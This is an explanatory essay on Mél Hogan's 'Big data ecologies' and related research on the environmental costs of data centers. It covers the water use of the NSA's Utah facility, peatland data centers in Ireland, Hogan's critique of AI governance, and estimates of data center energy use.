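# Mél Hogan's "Big data ecologies" and the environmental critique of data

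## Who is Mél Hogan, and what had she found about data centers before the essay?

Mél Hogan is a Canadian media scholar who studies data centers, the buildings full of servers where companies and governments store and process data. Her essay "Big data ecologies" appeared in the journal *ephemera* in 2018 and examines big data's relationship to the natural world, which it depends on and borrows language from. By then she had been studying data centers for about six years, focusing mostly on Facebook's storage sites and a surveillance facility in drought-prone Utah.

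Big data means the collection and analysis of very large datasets, and also the belief that more data yields more knowledge or profit. Hogan is at least as interested in the belief as in the datasets. In *Sustainable DNA*, a later published conversation with Verhoeven, she blames it for a willingness to build and maintain the machines "at all costs". The cloud is the industry's name for storage and computing done remotely in data centers. As The New Inquiry's *The Collection and the Cloud* pointed out, manufacturers typically sell personal computers with too little storage for what their owners now produce, so private archives end up in for-profit server farms. Hogan thinks the word "cloud" helps hide this infrastructure, sometimes intentionally.

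Hogan works in environmental media studies, which covers how media technologies use, affect and represent the natural environment. A scholar in the field might write about a film about a drought, or about the water that cools the servers streaming that film. There was still little humanities research on data centers when Hogan started. *Server Factories and Memory Mediators*, a conference abstract, cites her 2015 work and that of only a few others as recent research on the environmental and social impacts of data centers.

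### What a data center needs

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. When someone opens a social media page, servers find the stored text and pictures and send them back. Requests may come at any moment, so operators keep the machines running day and night. Nearly all the electricity a server draws ends up as heat. If the heat stays in the room, the chips slow down and failure rates rise, and if cooling stops altogether, the operator has to shut everything off quickly to prevent permanent damage (Chamayou, 2026). A data center therefore needs electricity both to run the machines and to cool them.

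Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the total power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.15, as ServerWatch's *Facebook Faces Up to Power and Cooling Challenge* explained, every 115 watts entering the building deliver 100 watts to the computing equipment. Facebook planned to cool the data center described in the article with outside air for 60 to 70 percent of the year. For the rest of the year, it would spray a fine mist of water into the incoming air. The water cools the air as it evaporates, but the vapor leaves the building, so the operator has to keep drawing more water. Conventional chillers need equipment that uses more energy. Operators can thus often reduce their use of electricity by using more water, or the reverse, so a low figure for either is hard to interpret without the other.

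The buildings also take up land, preferably cheap land near strong power lines. Operators replace the servers every few years, as parts fail or newer models do more work for the same power, and the old ones become electronic waste. Making the servers also requires mines and factories. Bruns's (2018) notes on a conference talk by Zane Cooper, in *The Materiality of Big Data Technologies*, record his description of a long supply chain of hardware behind big data, which draws on earth and labor that are hard to trace from the digital product.

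### From archives to Facebook's servers

On her website, Hogan dates her research on data centers to 2012, the year she completed a doctorate in communication at Concordia University in Montréal. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship in digital curation at the University of Colorado Boulder and a tenure-track post at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, before moving to the University of Calgary in 2016. According to the biography in Monoskop's *Mél Hogan*, her post at Calgary was the first in Canada devoted specifically to the environment within media studies. She is now an associate professor of film and media at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and her later work has turned to DNA-based data storage and AI.

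Hogan came to data centers through archives. An early author's note on MediaCommons, a scholarly publishing site, lists among her interests the failures of the archive's promise, data storage centers, and the politics of preservation. This background explains why her first major study of data centers, *Facebook Data Storage Centers as the Archive's Underbelly* (Hogan, 2013), treats Facebook as an archive. It starts from the roughly one billion profiles that users had by then filled with their own records. Unlike a traditional archive, with its address and finite shelves, Facebook's was housed in what she calls "enterprise zones" and "arctic hideaways", where hardly any user would ever see it. She concluded that this distance blinds people to the possible environmental harm of the service. The article appeared online in *Television & New Media* in 2013 and in print in January 2015.

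A short companion piece on MediaCommons, *The Node Pole as the Archive's Underbelly?*, describes the physical scale of Facebook's data centers. Its title refers to Luleå in northern Sweden, where Facebook had built its third storage center. Hogan describes three complexes there, each the size of the company's center in Forest City, North Carolina, which was double the size of the one in Prineville, Oregon. By her figures, Luleå was six times the size of the Prineville center. She adds that Facebook reportedly took up one of every seven minutes people spent online, and that global demand on its servers was doubling every 18 months.

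She gives no source for any of these figures, and none of them is a quantity of energy. The doubling rate needs the most care. Sustained for ten years, it means roughly a hundredfold increase, but it describes demand on servers, and electricity use need not grow as fast if each new generation of machines does more per watt. Scientific American's *Can Facebook Show How to Reduce the Growing Energy Use* gave a figure of 269 grams of carbon dioxide per active user, about the footprint of a medium latte. For a billion users, that is 269,000 tonnes. Whether that is a lot depends on how much one values the service, and this question was closer to Hogan's real interest. She wrote that the richest material for theory was in the justifications for the energy used, above all the ideal of an archive that is always on and never loses anything.

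She pursued that ideal in *The Archive as Dumpster*, a 2015 essay in the journal *Pivot*. She argues that archivists have always had to appraise, or decide what to keep, because shelves and conservation cost money. Cheap digital storage seems to remove that need. She cites the writer Stewart Brand, who predicted that there would always be more room than stuff to store, so nobody would ever need to throw anything away. People and companies then keep everything because the technology makes keeping easier than sorting, which Hogan calls hoarding. She argues that storing all this data on servers that stay switched on wastes electricity, land and water. The devices that produce the data end up as toxic scrap, and their buyers are rarely the ones who take them apart.

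The numbers in this essay are about growth. Hogan repeats the claim that about 90 percent of all existing data was less than two years old at the end of 2014, which she calls "a statistic often recirculated", and an estimate of upward of 25 billion internet-connected devices by 2020. To show that hoarding wastes electricity, she would have needed the share of a data center's power that goes to keeping files nobody opens rather than answering people's requests. If that share is small, deleting old email saves little, and the case has to rest on the power used to answer requests. She concedes that taking the archive to its "material extremes" may seem a stretch to readers, but replies that silence about the material side sustains the illusion of weightless storage.

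The essay linked businesses and agencies that critics usually treat separately, a connection Hogan could draw on later. It presents Google's email archive, Facebook's Timeline and the "collect-it-all mentality" of the US National Security Agency (NSA) as versions of one impulse to store data.

### The NSA's water in Utah

Hogan had been writing about the NSA since 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden gave the press classified documents on the agency's mass surveillance. At the time the agency was preparing a very large data center, nicknamed Bumblehive, in Bluffdale, at the edge of the Salt Lake Valley. Her first piece on it, *'Bumblehive' and 'Sealand'* (2013), written for the academic blog Culture Digitally, contrasts the center with Sealand, a self-declared micronation on a disused anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea. A company called HavenCo had tried for more than a decade,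 with repeated failures, to run servers there beyond the reach of any government, and Snowden's disclosures revived interest in the idea. Hogan uses the pair to ask what it means that people cannot get near the machines that hold their data. She also notes that plans prompted by the scandal to keep data within a country, such as Brazil's for local data centers, arguably give governments more control.

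Neither that piece nor the abstract of the longer article on the same comparison mentions water. Hogan wrote the longer article with Tamara Shepherd, then a fellow at the London School of Economics, for the *Journal of Information Policy*. According to the abstract, which Illinois Tech's *Assistant Professor of Communication Mél Hogan Published in Journal of Information Policy* reprints, they found that technological capacity now determines who owns data more than social norms or legal deliberation do. They proposed several policies but doubted that any would be enough against an agency like the NSA. The article contributed to her later argument the idea that whoever controls the site has a large say over the data, so the site is worth studying.

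Hogan brought the environment into her research with "Data Flows and Water Woes: The Utah Data Center", published in *Big Data & Society* in 2015. Sarah T. Roberts (2015), a digital labor researcher, interviewed her about the study in *Data Flows and Water Woes*. The center depended on water to cool its servers, and Utah is a dry state, so a question about surveillance became one about who owns a natural resource and who may sell it. Hogan's framework was new materialism, which treats physical matter as an active part of social life, but she wanted to do more with it than remind readers that water is matter. She claims that treating the environment as if it could never run out resembles the compulsion to track everything anyone does. She regards wastefulness and surveillance as guiding ideologies that researchers can document side by side at the Utah center.

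Hogan points to a resemblance between the NSA's data collection and its water use, but she does not show that either causes the other. An agency could collect just as much data in a building that used hardly any water. Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* reports that a commercial data center in Bluffdale, much smaller than the NSA's, cycled refrigerant and did not rely on evaporation. The NSA's heavy water use was at least partly a design decision, which arguably helps Hogan's argument, since the public can dispute such a decision.

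The NSA published little, so Hogan worked from the Snowden documents, news stories about activists, and a parody of a government website, which she calls "hilariously spoofed". These sources are good evidence of how people imagined the NSA's data center but weaker evidence of how it ran, and in the interview she gives no figure for its water use.

The public figures for the center's water use came from the local press. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* gave the highest, a projection based on an early estimate of 1,200 gallons a minute, but added that more recent estimates were closer to half that. The Salt Lake Tribune cited a projection of 1.2 million gallons a day and asked Bluffdale for the water records. The city refused, citing a state law on the security of government property and the NSA's unwillingness to have the records released. In March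 2014, Utah's records committee ordered the city to release them.

Metered water use was less alarming than the projections. Data Center Knowledge (2014) reported that the agency had contracted for a fixed monthly amount but used far less, about 4.9 million gallons in January 2014 and 2.8 million in February. A summer reading is a fairer test, because those were winter months and the center was only just opening. City Weekly's *Water Water* (2016) cites 6.6 million gallons for one August, or about 213,000 gallons a day, which is an eighth of the highest projection.

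In January 2014, the NSA paid nearly twice the ordinary rate for the water it actually used. Its bill was about $32,000, or roughly $6.50 per thousand gallons. Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014) had reported what sounds like a subsidy, with the NSA paying $2.05 per thousand gallons and other high-volume businesses paying $3.35.

So the Utah center is a poor example of a single building draining a desert, at least in its first years. The episode strengthens Hogan's argument about secrecy, because a newspaper had to appeal to a state committee to find out how much public water a federal agency was using. She was also right that water gave opponents a concrete issue to campaign on. The Tenth Amendment Center, an activist group, campaigned for laws to cut off public utilities to the NSA's surveillance sites, and other protesters flew an airship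 over the building and adopted the highway leading up to it. The August reading shows that they did not stop the supply. Hogan told Roberts that Utah was "just one site illustrative of a much larger phenomenon", which shifts the emphasis to the total consumption of an expanding industry. In the same interview she asserted, without giving a calculation, that the planet could not materially support consumption at the current rate of expansion.

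By 2018 Hogan was using the word ecology in her titles. *Data is airborne; Data is inborn* (Hogan, 2018), published in the March issue of the journal *First Monday*, is about "the labor of the body in technoecologies", a term that covers both machines and living surroundings. She had already written about bodies three years earlier in the dumpster essay, which discusses the staff of noisy server halls the size of football fields and the workers who die from melting down discarded electronics for their metals.

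## What does "Big data ecologies" argue?

In "Big data ecologies", Hogan turns from the resources that data centers use to the control that technology companies are gaining over the sources of those resources. The journal *ephemera* published the essay in the third issue of its 2018 volume, and its editors summarize it in their editorial, *Landscapes of political action*. By their account, Hogan argues that companies such as Google, Apple and Facebook are moving into managing ecosystems to expand their own operations. She follows them to several places where they were investing in, building or taking over infrastructure, including wastewater plants and forests. Calling a forest infrastructure is unusual, but it fits the argument because a company can use a forest, like a treatment plant, to secure something its operations need.

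Hogan challenges the common assumption that data companies are more or less immaterial by pointing to the electricity and water that data centers consume. She finds it paradoxical that companies with a reputation for sustainability use enormous amounts of natural resources to develop technologies that are supposed to fight environmental damage. She argues that greener data centers do not solve this problem, because they depend on a larger media ecosystem that itself depends on limited natural resources. She proposes the concept of "big data ecologies" to put infrastructure at the center of the discussion about how these companies are changing the world.

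Other scholars had already challenged the assumption that computing is immaterial. *Computing and the Environment* (Ensmenger and Slayton, 2017), the introduction to a special issue of *Information & Culture*, points out that computing depends on the physical environment. Hogan agrees, and adds that the companies respond to this dependence by trying to manage the environment themselves.

### Two meanings of "ecology"

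In biology, an ecosystem consists of the living things in a place and their non-living surroundings, such as water and soil. Software developers use "Hadoop ecosystem" to mean the programs that people have built to work with Hadoop, a system for storing and processing very large datasets across many computers. This use of the word keeps the idea that the parts depend on one another but leaves out their surroundings, such as the power stations that supply the computers.

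The metaphor also makes the industry look as if it grew by itself, when a fairly small number of companies and public bodies paid for the main digital platforms and decide how they work. The *ephemera* editors make a similar complaint about organizations in general. They quote a description of organization as "politics made durable", and argue that people justify existing arrangements as necessary when someone chose them and could have chosen differently. Talk of ecosystems arguably helps with that kind of justification, because an ecosystem isn't something people choose.

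Hogan's own term carries some of the same risk. The editors' summary places a "larger media ecosystem" beneath the data centers and explains it as a world of limited natural resources. But "media ecosystem" is normally a metaphor for devices, networks and the companies that run them, while rivers and forests belong to a literal ecosystem. The term is useful when readers use it to ask how the devices depend on the rivers, and much less useful when writers use it to move between the two without describing the connection.

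### What happens to the wastewater

Wastewater is a good test of this because reusing it sounds ecological in both senses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town treats a million gallons of sewage a day and releases the clean water into a river. A data center then takes 300,000 gallons of that water a day for cooling, evaporates 200,000 and sends the rest back. The company can truthfully advertise that it cools its servers with recycled water and takes nothing from the drinking supply, but the river now receives 800,000 gallons a day instead of a million.

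Whether anyone is worse off depends on the river. If the plant is near the coast and the water was about to reach the sea, probably hardly anyone is. In a dry valley, farmers and fish downstream may have depended on it. The phrase "recycled water" is accurate in both places, so someone has to trace the water to find out which case applies. Hogan's emphasis on infrastructure encourages this kind of work.

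The editors present the companies Hogan discusses as drivers of "neoliberal, global transformations", which roughly means that private companies and markets take over functions that governments used to perform. A company that builds a town's treatment plant would be a plausible example. But the town may also get a plant it could not have afforded, and its residents may be glad of it. To decide whether this is a takeover or a good deal, one would want to know who owns the plant, who gets water first in a drought, and who pays for maintenance if the data center closes. Residents can find it hard to get even basic facts like these, as the fight over the Utah water records showed.

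One reason a technology company might take an interest in forests is that they can supply carbon credits, each of which stands for a quantity of carbon dioxide that a project has absorbed or prevented. Since 2012, Microsoft has charged itself a fee for its carbon emissions and spent the money on renewable energy and carbon credits, some of them from distant forests. Because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, a forest on another continent can in principle make up for emissions from a data center in Virginia. But it cannot make up for the water or land the data center uses, so a company can be carbon neutral on paper while its neighbors still have legitimate complaints.

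### Is this extraction?

Extraction, in the environmental sense, means taking value from land, water or energy in one place for use elsewhere. A data center that evaporates a town's water to serve users in other countries fits this definition reasonably well, as does the mining that supplies materials for its servers. In the journal's description of the issue, titled *Landscapes of political action*, the editors apply a broad version of the idea to organizations of every kind, which they see as part of "chains of exploitation of cheap labour and raw material".

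They do not use the word "extraction" in summarizing Hogan's essay, though, and the takeovers she describes go beyond it. A company that buys a forest or builds a treatment plant gains a say over what happens to the resource later, including what other people may do with it, even if the company has not removed anything yet. That seems closer to enclosure, the old practice of fencing off land that villagers had used in common.

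The editors name no media theorists in their summary either, and they explain the argument through the companies' behavior. In the earlier Utah study, Hogan instead used new materialism to ask what water itself contributes to surveillance. The editors' focus on companies makes it easier to say who is responsible and to check the argument, since companies sign contracts and file for permits.

### How strong is the argument?

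The weakest and most sweeping claim is that data centers are "the largest and fastest growing consumers of electricity and water". This is the editors' wording for one of the facts Hogan draws on, not a quotation from her. Taken literally, "largest" is wrong, since farming uses far more water than data centers do and manufacturing uses far more electricity.

"Fastest growing" could be true of an industry that is still small. An industry that uses 1 percent of a country's electricity and grows by 20 percent a year adds 0.2 percentage points in the first year, while one that uses 30 percent and grows by 2 percent adds 0.6. The small industry would become important if it kept growing at that rate, because it would use about six times as much electricity after ten years, but the claim needs a forecast to support that. Hogan's examples of specific places are better evidence, because an industry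 with a small share of national consumption can still be the largest customer of one town's water system.

Hogan claims that greener data centers are not enough, partly because their environmental impact extends beyond running them, and she is right about that. A data center that runs entirely on wind power still contains servers made from mined metals, and its users need phones and networks. But resources can be limited without the industry being close to the limits. To show that it is close, she would need to compare rates of use with rates of supply for each material, because copper and river water, for example, run short in very different ways.

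The paradox is also less of a contradiction than it sounds, because the companies have a reasonable defense if a computer model saves more energy than it takes to build and run. To rule out that defense, Hogan needs a further premise, either that the model saves less energy than it uses or that the savings lead people to consume more. Her interpretive point that a company can enjoy a green reputation for what its products are supposed to do one day, while it is using water now, doesn't depend on this premise.

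The editors hope that the essay will provide "fertile ground for political contestation", though they hesitate to call the essay itself political action. An article by Alessandro Delfanti and Johan Söderberg in the same issue gives a reason for caution. They argue that hacking began as a counterculture but was largely absorbed by industry, and that criticism of capitalism can end up legitimizing capitalism once companies adopt that criticism. The same could happen to criticism of data centers, since a company that gives in to demands for renewable power can cite that power when it applies to build another data center.

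## How have Hogan and other scholars used the idea since 2018?

Scholars who cite "Big data ecologies" mostly do so in passing. The main exception is 2024 research on Ireland's electricity system, which uses the phrase to describe how technology companies keep their carbon accounts. For example, a company with a data center near Dublin can pay for electricity from a wind farm in Donegal, on the other side of the country, count that clean power against the power it uses, and report a total close to zero. That total leaves out the bog underneath the turbines and the strain on Dublin's grid. In this usage, big data ecologies are many different places reduced to figures a company can add up.

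This develops Hogan's idea as well as applying it. The *ephemera* editors have a broader aim, presenting her term as a way to put infrastructure at the center of the discussion. The two meanings are compatible, because a company that needs a low total has a reason to sign contracts for wind farms and forests, which are infrastructure in her sense. The Irish research therefore treats "greenwashing" as too narrow a word, since the companies are changing the energy system as well as their advertising.

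In *Big Data, Big Waste?* (2019), Federica Lucivero, an ethicist at Oxford, cites Hogan's essay for a single claim, that large technology companies present themselves as the industry best suited to manage natural resources. She adds that the same companies encourage people to produce more data and expect faster connections, increasing the demand they offer to manage.

The rest of the argument is Lucivero's own. She noticed that ethicists had written a great deal about privacy and fairness in big data but hardly anything about its environmental effects. Her main example is a 2014 report in which a United Nations expert group recommended collecting more data to support sustainable development. The group warned about privacy and inequality but overlooked the energy the data would use and the waste it would create.

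Lucivero's remedies are fairly mild. She compares data storage to driving, which people still do even though it harms the environment, and proposes financial incentives, awareness campaigns and environmental assessments for data projects. She also wants public institutions to help decide what is worth storing. Hogan had raised the same question in her dumpster essay, but Lucivero does not cite it, so the resemblance may come more from shared concerns than from influence.

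*Environmental Data Power*, a chapter by Brodie, Fratczak and colleagues published by Bristol University Press, lists Hogan's essay among the "formative and emerging work" it builds on, but doesn't discuss the essay's argument. On the water, minerals and energy that data centers need, the chapter instead cites Hogan's 2015 study of the NSA's data center in Utah.

Other scholars do the same. Velkova (2019) cites the Utah study as part of an earlier discussion of data centers' environmental impact, and so do the two regional case studies described below. Articles from 2019 may have been too far along to cite an essay from late 2018. But the Bristol chapter cites both works and still takes its evidence from the Utah study, perhaps because a study of one building and its water is easier to use.

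A citation count would be a poor guide to the essay's influence, because it would give equal weight to Lucivero's one sentence and the Irish reworking of the whole idea. "Hogan (2018)" can also mean Hogan's *First Monday* article on bodies and technoecologies, although all three works discussed here list the *ephemera* essay in their references. Similar vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence. Shivener and Edwards (2020) write about "data center ecologies" in *The Environmental Unconscious of Digital Composing*, but many writers were using the word ecology by then. The essay's direct influence looks modest, and Hogan has probably had more effect through the Utah study and the research field she helped to organize.

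### A field forms around data centers

That field, critical data center studies, is social science and humanities research on data centers. It began to form before the essay appeared. In September 2017 Hogan and the anthropologist Alix Johnson edited a collection on the geography of digital data for the journal *Imaginations*. Two months later the anthropologist Asta Vonderau held a workshop in Stockholm, partly at a working data center. Many of the same people then contributed to "The Nature of Data Centers," a 2019 issue of the journal *Culture Machine* with ten articles on subjects from bunkers to cloud gaming.

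Hogan and Vonderau edited the issue, and its title has a double meaning. Hogan and Vonderau (2019) explain in *Editors' Introduction to The Nature of Data Centres* that companies use nature both as a source of energy and as a way to look green. Data centers also come to seem natural, an unavoidable background to modern life, like air. The word "ecology" can also make them seem natural.

Some contributors criticized earlier research on grounds that could apply to Hogan's own. A.R.E. Taylor and Vicki Mayer argued that scholars who concentrate on machines and materials accept the industry's picture of the data center as a place without people, and so overlook questions about who owns it and the workers who build and maintain it, many employed by subcontractors. Hogan's Utah study, which focuses on water, is open to this objection, though her dumpster essay did discuss workers. Velkova complained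 that scholars paid too much attention to how monumental the buildings are and too little to how temporary they can be. This impermanence matters to a town that has offered a company land or tax breaks in the hope of lasting prosperity.

*Silicon Forest and Server Farms* (Levenda and Mahmoudi 2019) shows that cheap hydropower and plentiful cooling water, the natural advantages often used to explain the Pacific Northwest's data centers, are only part of the explanation. They do help explain the data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, where Google built its first in 2006, but the power there is cheap because of a series of 14 dams in the Columbia River basin, which followed the forced removal of Native Americans from the river's banks. Companies came to Prineville, where Facebook has the data center that Hogan compared with the one in Luleå, for the mild climate, favorable contracts with the local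 utility and enormous tax breaks, rather than for hydropower or water.

The region benefited less than the story of economic recovery implied. By Google's count, its operation in The Dalles directly employed about 200 people, half of them contractors, in an area where the closure of aluminum smelters had caused severe unemployment. Levenda and Mahmoudi fit these facts into a Marxist theory of how companies invest surplus capital in buildings and extract data from city life. A town council can use the facts about taxes and jobs without accepting the theory.

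By the 2020s, scholars were writing the history of the field. In *The making of critical data center studies*, Edwards, Cooper and Hogan (2025) give a participants' account of how its questions changed. Scholars had concentrated on making hidden infrastructure visible, and then began to connect it to efficiency, policy, popular culture and "planetary devastation". Other people were also organizing the field. *New Media & Society* devoted a special issue to data centers in 2023, and its editors, Velkova and Plantin (2023), noted in *Data centers and the infrastructural temporalities of digital media* that companies were planning new data centers on five continents, underwater and in space.

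An online bibliography, *Critical Data Center Studies*, lists more than forty books, along with many more articles and works of art going back to 2007. It defines the field broadly and includes, for example, Safiya Noble's book on racism in search engines, so its length makes the body of research on data centers themselves look somewhat larger than it is. "Big data ecologies" is one of about fifteen entries by Hogan and her co-authors.

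### Ireland's bogs

Writing about forests and wastewater plants, Hogan had asked who ends up managing land and resources when the data industry needs them. Research on Ireland takes up the same question. About a fifth of the country is peatland. Peat is partly decayed plant matter that builds up in wet ground, and it holds a great deal of carbon, which escapes when people drain or burn it. Bord na Móna, a company controlled by the Irish state, spent decades draining and burning peat to generate electricity. In 2018 it announced that it would stop by 2030. It then needed new uses for about 80,000 hectares, roughly 1 percent of the country, and its proposals included wind farms, carbon storage and data centers.

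In *Data sinks, carbon services*, Bresnihan and Brodie (2023) argue that these plans repeat an old pattern. Between 1809 and 1814, British colonial planners mapped the bogs as wasteland that they could drain for farming. After independence, the Irish state set out to turn the same "waste" into fuel. Now that the bogs are drained, planners again treat them as waste, to be used for wind turbines and servers. Each time, planners gave little weight to the people already using the land, such as households that cut turf for their own fires. The peat industry did bring secure jobs, housing and schools to the midlands, but Bresnihan and Brodie doubt that largely automated wind farms and data centers will do the same.

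According to Brodie and colleagues, data centers used 14 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2021, more than the 12 percent used by all rural homes combined. The grid operator expected the data centers' share to reach a quarter by 2030. After a de facto halt to new grid connections in Dublin, developers were planning 21 data centers outside the city, while 11 in Dublin were set to get around the halt by connecting to the gas network. Amazon had contracted to buy power from four Irish wind farms. One was at Meenbog in Donegal, where a catastrophic peat landslide occurred in 2020, an event that carbon accounting has no obvious way to include.

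Much of the evidence about the bogs concerns plans. Bresnihan and Brodie did most of their research during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they could hardly visit the area, and many of the projects existed only in policy documents and on maps. They can show how officials and companies described the land and planned to use it, but they have much less evidence of how the projects affected people living there. To judge the projects fairly, one would also have to compare the wind farms with what they replace, since burning peat pollutes the air more than burning coal. Bresnihan and Brodie cite Hogan's Utah study among earlier work on the waste that data centers produce, but they draw their approach mainly from colonial history and research on energy.

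### From data centers to DNA

After 2018, Hogan turned from individual buildings to the data center industry as a whole. She and Sean Willett, who had contributed to the *Culture Machine* issue, made a podcast about the "data center industrial complex" and its implications for the environment, surveillance and genomics, the study of organisms' complete DNA. Its three episodes came out between 2019 and 2021, and Hogan published a book chapter with the same title in 2021. The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", which President Eisenhower used in 1961 for the combined influence of the armed forces and the companies that supply them. It suggests that the businesses and governments involved in data centers share an interest in expansion, whether or not the public needs the extra capacity.

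Hogan also wrote about other ways of running servers. She and Kate Jacobson published an article on retrofitted data centers in 2019, and in 2022 she and eight colleagues published a piece on the environmental footprint of hosting Mastodon, a social network that people can run on their own servers.

Hogan's biography for a 2022 workshop on archives lists her subjects as data centers, "death in the cloud" and genomic media. DNA data storage is one example of the overlap between genomics and media. Software translates a file's ones and zeros into a sequence of the four chemical units of DNA, and a laboratory manufactures molecules with that sequence. To read the file, a machine sequences the molecules and software translates the result back. DNA is extremely compact and needs no electricity to hold data, so it seems to answer Hogan's complaint about servers that stay switched on. But writing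 and reading it are slow and expensive, so it suits rarely opened archives better than a social media page.

Hogan discussed DNA storage with Deb Verhoeven. If Hogan is right that the belief in big data drives the building of data centers, a better storage medium would not end the hoarding she described in 2015. It might even encourage hoarding, since people would have less reason to delete anything. But it could also save a lot of electricity, so hoarding would do less environmental harm.

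### Hogan on AI and AI safety

In 2024 Hogan published several pieces on AI, including "The Fumes of AI" in the journal *Critical AI*, "AI is a Hot Mess", and "Extractive AI", which she wrote with Théo Lepage-Richer. The titles continue her earlier emphasis on computing as a physical industry that gives off heat and uses resources.

Hogan addresses AI safety directly in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), an article with Gwendolyn Blue of the University of Calgary. They criticize the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 voluntary commitments for AI research and development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, produced the list in 2017 at an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in California. About 140 scientists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering after a voluntary pause in some experiments.

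Many scientists remember the 1975 meeting as a success because it made laboratories safer and helped researchers avoid strict government regulation. Blue and Hogan side with critics who think it got democracy wrong. The scientists discussed only risks they knew how to handle, such as organisms escaping from a laboratory, and not what the technology was for or who would profit from it. Some organizers of the original meetings later had doubts too. At a follow-up in 2000, participants agreed that the model no longer suited the times, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts. Paul Berg, the biochemist who had led the effort, wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

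Blue and Hogan see AI as such a field. They argue that the 2017 conference let people with a financial interest in AI set the terms for governing it, while leading critics of the industry were absent. They also object to the institute's longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. They call the principles "a harmful diversion" and argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that researchers have already documented, including discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage. They cite Hogan's Utah study on the environmental damage.

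This is close to the claim Lucivero took from "Big data ecologies" about companies that consume natural resources and offer to manage them. Here, the people developing AI offer to write its rules. In both cases, Hogan objects to an industry's claim to be the best qualified to solve problems it is helping to cause.

Hogan treats AI safety as a question about who makes the rules. She and Blue mention alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers intend, only as one item in a list of the institute's aims. They do not examine how hard the problem is or what might happen if nobody solves it.

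Blue and Hogan's case about risk is weaker than their case about democracy. An invitation-only conference is a poor way to make rules for everyone, even if the people invited are right about the danger. But a warning can be true even if rich people promote it for selfish reasons. Blue and Hogan repeatedly place the danger in the distant future, yet the 2023 statement they cite, which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, compares it to pandemics and nuclear war. Those threaten people who are alive now, so one can worry about extinction without being a longtermist. Their account of effective altruism is also unreliable in places. They attribute it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describe it as a case for creating wealth, but William MacAskill, Toby Ord and others did most to develop it, as an attempt to use evidence to do the most good.

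They are also skeptical of the institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They note that it offered society a "chance to adapt" to AI but not to decide its direction, and they think profit-seeking companies were very unlikely to comply. However, the letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one, so its proposal is hard to describe as self-regulation.

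Blue and Hogan's own proposals are more political. They want public debate about the purposes of AI, a transfer of its profits from private owners to the public, and broader changes to institutions that concentrate power. They warn that public consultation can become an end in itself and replace real political struggle. They also want stronger regulation to halt harmful applications. Here they have more in common with the letter's signatories than their criticism implies, because a regulator strong enough to shut down a discriminatory system would have some of the power needed to stop the training of a dangerous one.

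## How well does the critique hold up against measurements and objections?

When Hogan published "Big data ecologies" in 2018, the world's data centers were using only slightly more electricity than in 2010. Masanet, Shehabi, Lei and colleagues (2020) reached this result with a detailed model of the industry in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. Koomey (2020), a co-author, gives the totals in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* as 194 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6 percent. The 2018 total was about 1 percent of the world's electricity. Over the same period, the amount of computing, measured by the number of virtual machines, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, and storage capacity rose 26-fold.

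Greater efficiency explains nearly all the difference. Servers came to use about a quarter as much energy for the same work, software let each server run more virtual machines, and much of the work moved to large data centers with better cooling. So the *ephemera* editors were probably wrong when they wrote in their summary that data centers were the fastest growing consumers of electricity.

Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use*, explain how exaggerated figures arise. Some researchers scaled up an old estimate by the growth in internet traffic or investment, which ignores gains in efficiency. Another popular claim was that data centers emit as much carbon dioxide as aviation. Masanet and Lei calculate that this would require each kilowatt-hour data centers use to produce about 4.4 kilograms of CO2, more than four times what an average coal plant emits per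 kilowatt-hour.

Data center electricity use is no longer flat. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, more than twice the 2018 figure. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that was 17 percent more than in 2024, and consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent. The agency projected about 950 TWh for 2030. Its November 2026 outlook puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh under a scenario that Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) identifies as the agency's Stated Policies Scenario.

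Efficiency has kept improving, and according to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But the number of users has tripled in a year, and making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Masanet's team calculated that known improvements could offset one more doubling of demand after 2018, and Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) quotes his warning about "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade". Citing the team's paper today as proof that efficiency will keep consumption flat contradicts that warning.

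Efficiency may even have caused some of the growth, by making AI cheap enough to use for many more tasks. If so, that would supply a premise Hogan's argument needed: that savings lead people to consume more. But the totals can't confirm this, because nobody knows how much AI people would have used if it had stayed expensive.

### How much of this has anyone measured?

Most of these numbers come from models, because few operators publish meter readings. The most detailed recent US figures are in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, and projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent.

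The researchers estimate how many machines of each kind are running, multiply by the average power each draws and by the 8,760 hours in a year, and then multiply by power usage effectiveness to add cooling and other overhead. The inputs are hard to establish. Counts of AI chips come from market research firms, which partly estimate them from sales revenue and an assumed average price. For custom chips, such as those Google designs for itself, the researchers had only worldwide numbers, so they assumed that all the chips go to the United States.

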